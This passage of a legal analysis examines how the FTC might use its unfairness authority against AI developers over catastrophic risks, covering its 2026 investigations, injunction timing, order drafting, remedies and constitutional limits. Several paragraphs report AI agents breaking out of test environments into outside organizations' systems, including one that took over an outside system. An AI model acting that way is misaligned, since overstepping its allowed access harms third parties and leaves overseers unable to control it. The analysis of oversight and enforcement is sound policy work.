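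Past break-ins that did no lasting harm are also weak evidence that future ones will do none, although the developer might cite them. If 1 in 4 break-ins led to disaster, the chance of getting through ten without one would be only about 6 percent, so ten harmless break-ins would be fairly good evidence that the danger is not that high. But if 1 in 50 led to disaster, the chance of getting through all ten would be 82 percent, so ten harmless break-ins cannot rule out a danger of that size, which is still serious.

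Future break-ins might also differ from past ones. Anthropic has suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training, which should make a similar accident less likely. But more capable agents could reach systems that today's agents cannot. The FTC would need evidence about the agents and safeguards a company is using now.

Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight during the break-ins. Ferguson, who regards AI systems as tools, has said that the logs show systems following instructions. A developer would argue that such accidents come from badly designed tests, which it can fix. But an agent could cause a disaster without intending harm. The model that took over an outside system was working on an impossible task, and an agent with equally bad instructions could disable a hospital.

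The most useful new evidence would probably come from realistic trials. If researchers built a copy of a hospital's network and ran the agents near it a thousand times, they could count how often the agents entered it and how often they disabled something important. Those counts could replace two of the invented figures. The FTC's estimate would then no longer be mostly guesswork, although the trials would not show how often agents come near real hospitals' networks.

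Ferguson might hesitate to approve a complaint based on such an estimate. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson objected in January 2025 to part of an FTC staff report on AI partnerships because the staff had tried to "speculate" about effects on competition. The break-ins are firmer evidence, but the feared shutdown is still a prediction.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The agency had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to an unnamed source in a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished. If so, the attack cannot have been the original reason for the investigation.

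The FTC is also investigating METR, an independent research group that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to study safety incidents involving their agents, according to a report published the same day (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*).

On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands but would not discuss them further. Anthropic later confirmed much of the scope in its share filing, saying the FTC wanted material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security.

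On October 26, the day Anthropic's filing became public, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. A spokesperson confirmed the demand to Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. Anthropic had warned investors in the filing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

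According to Infobae, the FTC had not announced a date for the testimony or any formal action against either company as of November 4. It has also not said publicly which practices it thinks might be unfair or how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. No description of the demands so far uses the word "catastrophe", and the agency may be interested only in injuries that have already happened.

In a more familiar kind of case, the FTC and 20 states sued Dollar General on the day the agency demanded the testimony, alleging that the retailer charged more at checkout than the price on the shelf (Crowell & Moring, *FTC Blog Updates*, 2026). The FTC can test that allegation by comparing price tags with receipts.

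### Where deception may be easier to prove

The requests for marketing materials and privacy policies suggest that the FTC is also considering deception. If a company told customers that its agents could not leave a testing environment while its engineers knew of several escapes, the FTC could allege deception without estimating the chance of a disaster.

The share filing could also be useful here. A company that warns investors it cannot guarantee its safeguards should be careful about telling customers that its product is safe. The two statements might be consistent, since people call cars safe while knowing that they crash, but the warning would be hard to reconcile with a promise that a safeguard always works.

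Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC could also enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in September 2026. Whether it could depends on who relied on them. A public promise of outside audits might influence a hospital's choice of AI model, and breaking the promise could then deceive the hospital. The FTC would have a weaker case if only the president's staff had noticed the promise.

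Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands. Their attorneys general alleged that the company had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. They may be able to prove this with the company's statements and its users' experiences. A similar case by the FTC would not address most of the danger in cases A and B.

### The complaint and demand of 2023

The FTC had received a broader request in March 2023, when the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked it to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. The group called the model biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. The group relied heavily on OpenAI's own system card, which described dangers such as tailored propaganda and malicious code.

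In July 2023, the public learned that the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information. The agency asked how the company developed its models, protected personal data and dealt with false statements that its chatbot made about real people. These questions were about recognizable injuries, such as a leak of a customer's payment details or a false accusation that damages somebody's reputation, and not about the danger to the whole public that the Center had seen in the release of GPT-4.

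The 2026 demands are more than twice as long, and the FTC can now ask about agents that have broken into other organizations' systems. In 2023 the Center could point mainly to what OpenAI said its model might do. But both investigations seem to start from injuries the agency already knows how to handle. By early November 2026 the FTC had announced no formal action against OpenAI from either one.

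### Whether using tests as evidence discourages testing

The FTC would depend heavily on what developers have learned about their own models, which could make developers less willing to test them. Two companies might have equally dangerous models. If one spends $10 million on tests, discovers that its model can help with pathogens, and publishes the result, while the other does no testing, an FTC lawyer who reads both companies' websites will find evidence against only the first.

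The FTC can use civil investigative demands to obtain unpublished documents, so a company that runs a test gains less than it might expect by hiding the result. But the FTC can't obtain results from a test that nobody ran, so the safest course for a cynical company would be not to test.

Not testing a model has legal risks too. In *Neovi*, Judge McKeown refused to protect a company that had deliberately ignored fraud. The FTC could similarly argue that releasing a powerful model without testing it is itself an unfair practice. But it would still have to show that injury was likely, and the tests the developer didn't run might have been its best evidence.

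A better reply is that the FTC can judge a company by what it did after the test. A developer that discovers its model helps with pathogens and adds a filter before release can use the test to show that it took care. If it releases the model unchanged, the test is evidence that it knew about the danger and did nothing. Companies willing to act on the results would then have a reason to test, but they might still worry that after an accident the FTC would decide the filter should have been stronger.

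Other areas of law already give up some evidence to encourage safety. If a shop repairs its stairs after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove that the shop was careless. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty if they report within ten days and the mistake did not involve an accident or a crime. The FTC could promise similar leniency to developers that promptly report a dangerous test result and fix the problem. The agency would give up some cases against careful companies but would probably learn about more dangers.

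Developers are not completely free to stay silent. A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about its important risks. In October 2026 a White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs announced that every AI company must report incidents immediately. Infobae, citing Ars Technica, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had been slow to report some of theirs, so relying on goodwill had not fully worked. Both duties concern risks and incidents that a company already knows about, but neither requires it to spend another month searching for new ones.

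The objection applies most strongly to outside evaluators. A developer can choose whether to let a group like METR examine its models and how much to show it. If METR's findings are used in a lawsuit against the developer, other companies may give evaluators less access or insist on contracts that keep evaluators' reports short. The FTC could reduce that risk by asking developers for the underlying logs and seeking evaluators' opinions only if it had no other way to learn what happened.

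## What the FTC could order, and whether a court would uphold it

Even if the FTC proved that a developer's weak safeguards were unfair, it would need a remedy that a court would enforce. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Its main remedy is an order to stop the unfair conduct, so much depends on when it asks for the order and how precisely it describes that conduct.

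### When the FTC can get an injunction

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC ask a federal court for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. That phrase concerns when the company acts, while "likely to cause" in Section 5(n) concerns the chance that the act will hurt someone. For example, a man who plans to leave a loaded gun in a playground tomorrow is about to do something dangerous, whether or not a child is likely to find it.

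Section 13(b) can apply even when the injury is remote. If the developer in case A has announced that it will release its model on Tuesday, the release is about to happen, even though the attack may be centuries away. If offering the model is unfair, the developer violates the law every day it does so from Tuesday on. But the FTC would still have to show that the injury is likely, because a release can be imminent without being illegal.

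Courts have read the timing requirement narrowly. In the Third Circuit's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Shire Viropharma, Inc* (2019), the FTC alleged that the drug company Shire had delayed cheaper generic versions of its antibiotic Vancocin by sending the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 43 filings between 2006 and 2012, many of them just when the FDA seemed close to approving a rival. In April 2012 the FDA rejected Shire's petition and approved three generics. Shire sold the drug in 2014, and the FTC did not sue until nearly five years after the filings had ended.

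The FTC (2018) argued in its appeal that when a company has already broken the law, "about to" covers a reasonable likelihood that it will do so again. The Third Circuit rejected this reading and held that the phrase "means something more than a past violation and a likelihood of recurrence," but did not say how much more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Will the FTC Need to Rethink its Enforcement Playbook* (2018), a district court in Georgia had already written in another case that the words evoke "imminence."

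The FTC warned that companies would escape by stopping their violations shortly before it sued. The Third Circuit answered that the agency could still pursue past violations through its own administrative process. In that process, the FTC can act against a company that "has been or is using" an unfair practice. Those words don't cover a future release, so the FTC would have to rely on Section 13(b) to stop one.

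The administrative process is also slow. The FTC took nearly three years to go from its complaint against LabMD to an order, and an AI developer would probably replace its model more than once in that time. The FTC can ask a court for a preliminary injunction while its own case continues, but the judge must weigh the interests on both sides and the agency's chance of winning.

In case B, the developer might stop testing after the break-ins and argue that it is in the same position as Shire. The comparison is weak if the developer has only paused, because it can restart a test in an afternoon, while Shire no longer owned the drug and had little reason to send more filings. If internal messages showed that the developer planned to resume in the same enclosure the next month, the FTC could plausibly argue that a violation was about to happen. If the developer had rebuilt the enclosure, the FTC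 would probably have to use its administrative process.

Timing matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can take the files down a week later and say that it has stopped, but other people will have copied them by then, and no injunction against the developer can bring those copies back. The FTC would need to act before publication, when it would know the least about what the model can do.

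*Shire* binds only the federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the U.S. Virgin Islands. The FTC usually has some choice about where to sue, so it could avoid those courts, but a judge elsewhere might still find *Shire*'s reasoning persuasive.

### Why "reasonable" security was too vague

The FTC's order against LabMD would have lasted until at least 2036. It required the company to maintain a data security program "reasonably designed" to protect patients' information. According to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC LabMD Order, Does Not Challenge FTC Authority*, this meant assessing risks, adopting reasonable safeguards against them, overseeing vendors and adjusting the program after testing it.

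In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit vacated the order. Judge Gerald Tjoflat objected mainly that it prohibited nothing. Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes his criticism that the order required a "complete overhaul" of LabMD's security while saying "precious little about how this is to be accomplished."

Tjoflat's reasoning depended on what happens when a company disobeys an order. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), which had supported Shire in its case, explains that a court can enforce an order only on clear and convincing evidence that the company violated it. That standard is higher than the preponderance of the evidence the FTC needs to prove an ordinary civil claim. Tjoflat thought the FTC could never meet it if the order required only that the company act reasonably.

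Suppose a court ordered an AI developer to keep "reasonable" safeguards, and the FTC later complained that the developer had only one filter when it needed two. The FTC's expert would testify that every careful company uses two, and the developer's expert that one is enough. A judge who found both experts credible could not call the violation clear. If she sided with the FTC anyway, she would be adding a second filter to the order after the developer had supposedly broken it, and six months later the FTC might ask for a third. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC’s Remedial Powers* explains that the Eleventh Circuit feared district judges would have to decide what the order required in this way.

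An FTC order needs to be more specific than the standard of reasonableness that juries apply to drivers and doctors. A jury in a negligence case decides whether someone must pay for an injury, while a judge who enforces an order can punish disobedience itself, which is fairer if people could tell what the order required. Under the decision, the FTC can therefore still argue that a company's conduct was unreasonable, as long as the order that follows is specific.

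The Eleventh Circuit did not decide whether LabMD had injured anyone. Hunton's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Data Security Order* notes that the judges assumed, for the sake of argument, that the company's poor security had invaded patients' privacy and was an unfair practice. The judgment therefore helps neither side on how likely an injury must be.

### Two drafts of an AI safeguard order

An order against the developer in case A would fail in the Eleventh Circuit if it read like this:

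> The company shall maintain a safety program reasonably designed to prevent its models from contributing to mass harm. It shall adjust the program as risks change.

The following draft has a better chance:

> The company shall not offer Model X, or any model that replaces it, without a filter that blocks requests for instructions on growing or altering the pathogens listed in Appendix A. Every 90 days, the company shall run the 2,000 test requests in sealed Appendix B through the filter. If the filter misses more than 20, the company shall, within 24 hours, stop Model X from answering questions about microbiology until the filter passes.

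The second draft is a prohibition, and a judge could check compliance by counting. It also orders only the safeguard whose absence made the practice unfair. Tjoflat suggested that a similarly narrow order might have worked against LabMD if the FTC had limited its complaint to the file-sharing program. The agency could have ordered the company to stop employees from installing unauthorized software.

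The second draft has obvious weaknesses as a safety measure. The developer could tune its filter to the 2,000 test requests and miss the same requests in different words. The test requests would not cover a new pathogen. They also have to be secret, because a public list would help people get around the filter. A judge can seal an appendix containing them, but the developer must see enough of it to know what the order requires.

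The order could also become outdated long before it expired. The FTC can reopen an order when the facts or the law change, as it did with Rytr, but that takes time and the company may resist. An order that sets a required result, such as missing no more than 20 of 2,000 requests, could still make sense in five years, while one that requires a particular kind of filter might not.

An order in case B would be easier to write. The FTC could forbid the developer from using internet-connected computers to test agents on hacking tasks. That ban would be about as clear as a ban on LimeWire, and it would address the kind of mistake that let Anthropic's models reach outside systems. It would not stop agents from escaping during other kinds of work, but the FTC could seek a broader order if it proved that those escapes also made the practice unfair.

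### How much a violation would cost

The FTC once used Section 13(b) to recover money as well as to stop misconduct. According to the Congressional Research Service, several appeals courts had held that the power to issue a permanent injunction implied a power to order refunds and the surrender of profits. The orders against Accusearch and Wells came from that period.

The Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker ran companies that made short-term loans online and misled borrowers about the cost. A district court had ordered him and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that Section 13(b) gave the court no power to do so, because the section mentions only injunctions.

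Section 19 of the Act still allows refunds and damages, but only if the company broke a rule or the FTC first wins an administrative case. If the FTC takes the administrative route, it must also show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was "dishonest or fraudulent." The developer in case A told the truth, so the FTC would struggle to meet that condition even after an attack. The victims' families could sue under state law, but the FTC could not collect compensation for them.

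The FTC can seek penalties if the developer disobeys an administrative order. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per violation, and each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation. If a judge counted only one violation a day, a developer that left out the $20 million filter for a year would owe at most 365 × $53,088, or about $19.4 million, which is slightly less than the cost of obeying the order.

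A judge could, however, count violations more strictly, perhaps treating each forbidden answer as a separate one. She could also order the developer to comply and hold it in contempt if it refused. Breaking an FTC order can be expensive. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 order on privacy.

An administrative win against one developer could also affect others. If the FTC wins a contested case and issues a final order, it can seek penalties from other companies that engage in the same practice knowing that the FTC has found it unlawful. A settlement does not have this effect. Rival developers would therefore have a strong interest in how the first case ended.

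### Why a general rule would take years

With a rule, the FTC could require a safeguard from every developer at once and seek penalties for a first violation if the company knew or should have known about the rule. But Congress gave the agency an unusually slow procedure for writing rules about unfair practices. The FTC must publish an early notice and invite comments, publish the proposed text, and offer a hearing at which people may be able to cross-examine witnesses about disputed facts. It must also explain why it thinks the practice is prevalent.

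The FTC proposed its rule on consumer loans in 1975 and finished it in 1984, and the lenders' court challenge lasted until 1985. The agency can work faster when a rule has few opponents. It completed a rule against fake reviews in less than two years, from late 2022 to August 2024. AI developers would probably fight a rule on pathogen filters harder than anyone fought the rule on fake reviews.

A court may strike down an FTC rule if the agency skips a required step in making it. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a rule meant to make subscriptions easier to cancel because the FTC had not published a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The law requires that analysis when a rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. A rule for AI developers would reach that amount if it led five of them to spend $20 million each a year on a filter.

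A slow rule would still be better than none if the danger lasted. But an official who began work on one in 2026 would have to guess what AI models will be able to do in 2030, and write requirements for those models that are specific enough to enforce.

### Who decides what "likely" means

For forty years, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute it administered. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what the best reading is.

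A developer could use this to argue that the FTC has no authority over case A. The FTC has authority over a practice only if the practice causes injury or is likely to, and a judge must give "likely" its best meaning, whatever the Commission thinks it means. People do not ordinarily call a 1 in 1,000 chance likely.

The FTC's case for deference seems weaker for the word "likely" than for "unfair". The agency might argue that Congress deliberately left the meaning of "unfair" to it in 1914. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to give agencies this discretion, and in 2018 the Eleventh Circuit still gave "some deference" to the FTC's judgment that a practice was unfair. But "likely" appears in a 1994 provision that limits the FTC's authority, and it would be odd for Congress to limit the agency and then let it decide what the limit meant.

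The FTC's better reply is that *Loper Bright* changed who interprets the law but not who finds the facts. When a court reviews an administrative case, it must accept the Commission's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The Eleventh Circuit described substantial evidence as "more than a mere scintilla" but less than a preponderance. Suppose credible experts put the chance of another break-in at anywhere from 10 to 60 percent, and the Commission chose 55. A court would probably have to accept that figure, even if the judges would have chosen 30. The judges would then decide for themselves whether 55 percent is "likely."

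This would help the FTC when the probability is disputed, as in case B, but not in case A, where both sides agree on 1 in 1,000. It also gives the FTC a reason to choose its own slower process, since it gets no deference on the facts when it sues in a district court. To win case A, the agency would need to convince judges that the sliding scale is the best reading of the statute.

### Whether the FTC would be deciding a major question

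The major questions doctrine prevents agencies from claiming sweeping new powers under old or general laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied it to an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move electricity production away from coal. Because the plan would have reshaped an entire industry, the Court held that the agency needed "clear congressional authorization," and that a little-used part of the Clean Air Act did not provide it.

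Developers would argue that how society controls its most powerful AI systems is a question of enormous economic and political importance. Only Congress can answer such questions or clearly tell an agency to answer them. Congress was not thinking about AI when it banned "unfair" practices in 1938 or when it defined the limits of that ban in 1994.

The best reply is that the FTC can bring a case over one company's missing safeguard without answering that question. The agency would be telling one developer to install one filter at a cost of $20 million a year. For decades it has told individual companies to take specific precautions, and it would still have to prove every element of Section 5(n). Most new technologies did not exist when Congress wrote the law, so novelty alone cannot make every case about a new technology a major question.

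A licensing system, or a halt to the most advanced models, would be very different.

| | Order on one firm's missing filter | Licensing or halting frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | One company that the FTC has proved acted unfairly | The whole industry, including careful companies |
| Benefits to weigh | The cost of the filter, including lost uses | Everything the models would do for people |
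| Similar use of Section 5 | Orders on data security | None |
| Major questions challenge | Probably fails | Very likely succeeds |

When Congress wants an agency to approve products before sale, it usually creates the system in detail, as it did for new drugs. Section 5 contains no such system. The 2023 request to stop further commercial releases of GPT-4 named only one company, but it was closer to a halt than to an order about a filter.

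Some orders would be hard to classify. If the FTC required a single developer to get its approval before each new release, it would have created a license for that developer. If it obtained the same terms from the other four or five leading companies, the companies could fairly say the agency had built a licensing system one order at a time. The agency would be safer with an order that specifies what a filter must do and leaves the decision to release the model to the developer.

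The FTC's most dramatic evidence could hurt its case, because talking about the end of civilization makes the issue sound like one for Congress. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that would have required vaccination or regular testing for about 84 million workers. The government expected the rule to save more than 6,500 lives, but the majority distinguished workplace dangers from a "universal risk" that people face everywhere. A developer could similarly argue that a pathogen threatens people as members of the public, not as consumers. The FTC should therefore focus on the missing filter and say as little as possible about the threat to humanity.

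Developers could also quote the FTC, which used similar reasoning when it gave up discrimination claims in August 2026. The agency could respond that an order about one filter does not create a new branch of civil rights law, but it would have to explain why it had become less cautious.

### Fair notice

The Constitution does not allow the government to punish people for breaking a law they could not have understood. A developer might argue that the FTC therefore cannot hold it responsible for leaving out a particular filter. It might say that it had no way to know this was illegal, because Section 5 doesn't mention AI safeguards, the FTC has issued no rule about them, and experts disagree about which ones work.

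LabMD made a similar argument, which the Commission rejected and the Eleventh Circuit did not reach. Wyndham also made it and lost. Judge Ambro held that because the statute requires companies to weigh the likely harm against the cost of preventing it, Wyndham needed only fair notice that a court might find its security inadequate. After the second break-in, Wyndham could hardly claim it lacked that notice. A developer whose own tests show that its model helps people grow pathogens is in a similar position, especially if its competitors already use the filter.

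The limits on the FTC's power to obtain money help it answer a developer's argument that it lacked fair notice. If the agency asks only for an order about future conduct, the developer pays nothing for what it did before, and the order gives notice of what is required. The developer's argument would be much stronger if the FTC sought penalties for a first offense, which it generally cannot do.

Two facts would strengthen the developer's argument in case A. First, no company can calculate in advance how a judge will apply a sliding scale with no minimum probability, particularly when estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred. Second, the Commission reversed itself in Rytr, and a developer that read its December 2025 order might reasonably have concluded that the agency would not hold it responsible for what a few users did with a lawful tool. The FTC may change its mind, but it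 should announce the change before applying it. A public statement that releasing a model with a known pathogen problem and no filter may be unfair would remove most of this objection, even without the force of law.

### Whether weapons belong to other agencies

Finally, a developer would argue that the FTC is not qualified to judge the danger. Congress has given responsibility for biological weapons, exports of dangerous technology and national security to other parts of the government, which have scientists and access to classified intelligence. The FTC's staff are mostly lawyers and economists. The developer would conclude that Congress would not have given the same subjects to a consumer protection agency without saying so.

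The conclusion is too broad, because federal agencies often have overlapping responsibilities. The FTC brought its case against LabMD even though the company already had to follow federal health privacy rules that another agency enforces. Section 5 also exempts particular industries, such as banks and airlines, which suggests that Congress knew how to keep the FTC out when it wanted to. The FTC would have to show only that a commercial product lacked an inexpensive safeguard, without deciding who might build a weapon or how the country should respond. It could call scientists from other agencies as witnesses.

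The argument against the FTC's authority would be much stronger if Congress set up a separate system for regulating AI. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the FDA could not regulate tobacco as a drug, partly because Congress had passed several laws that assumed tobacco would stay on the market. Congress has passed no comparable laws on AI models that could help people build weapons. If it gave another agency the job of approving safeguards, a judge might well conclude that the FTC could not demand different ones.

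Until then, a developer would have to rely on the FTC's discretion, which the agency used when it refused the aerosol petition. National security could still affect a trial in practice, because the best evidence about who wants to use a pathogen may be secret, and the officials who hold it may refuse to let the FTC use it in court. The agency would then have to prove its case with public evidence, which is weakest on this point.

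### Who decides whether to sue

For most of its history, the FTC had some independence from the White House. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these reasons. He wrote that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The firings left two commissioners, both Republicans, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026).

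Slaughter sued to get her job back and won in the lower courts. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it on his behalf. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so its work is executive. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Court had ruled against President Roosevelt's firing of another FTC commissioner.

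In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the majority had relied on an incomplete history to upset more than a century of law and practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). She also objected that the majority gave no good reason for treating the Federal Reserve differently. The Court had protected the Fed's governors from removal at will on the same day.

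Section 5(n) is unchanged, and the commissioners still vote on whether to issue a complaint, but they now know that the president can fire them for how they vote. A president who wanted a case against an AI developer could remove commissioners who refused to bring it, and one who thought the case would hurt American companies could remove those who supported it. The Senate has to confirm permanent replacements, so a president can remove commissioners faster than he can permanently replace them.

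Greater presidential control could make the FTC faster in an emergency. After a serious incident, a president could insist that the agency seek an injunction immediately, and voters would know whom to blame if it did nothing. But presidential control also gives developers a reason to take their arguments to the White House instead of the agency. The FTC already follows the administration's policy on innovation closely, as it showed in the Rytr reversal, and commissioners who disagree with that policy now have less protection from removal.

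Changes of president may weaken long-term safeguards most, because a case like LabMD's can last longer than a presidential term and an order can last twenty years. A developer that expects the next president to be friendlier might delay a case instead of settling, or accept an order and later ask a new Commission to reopen it. A developer that expects a stricter president would have the opposite incentive, and might install the filter early.

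The Congressional Research Service notes that the decision may also affect administrative law judges, who decide cases inside agencies. One such judge, Chappell, dismissed the FTC staff's case against LabMD. If a president could remove a judge like him at will, a developer would have less reason to trust the agency's internal process, and the courts might be more skeptical of its findings.

Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of commissioners or a supermajority for important actions. Either change might make political pressure less effective, but would also make it harder for the FTC to act quickly against a real danger. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, doubted that a president would sign a law that reduced his control over such agencies. The attorneys general of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October do not answer to the president, but they must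 rely on their states' consumer protection laws instead of Section 5.
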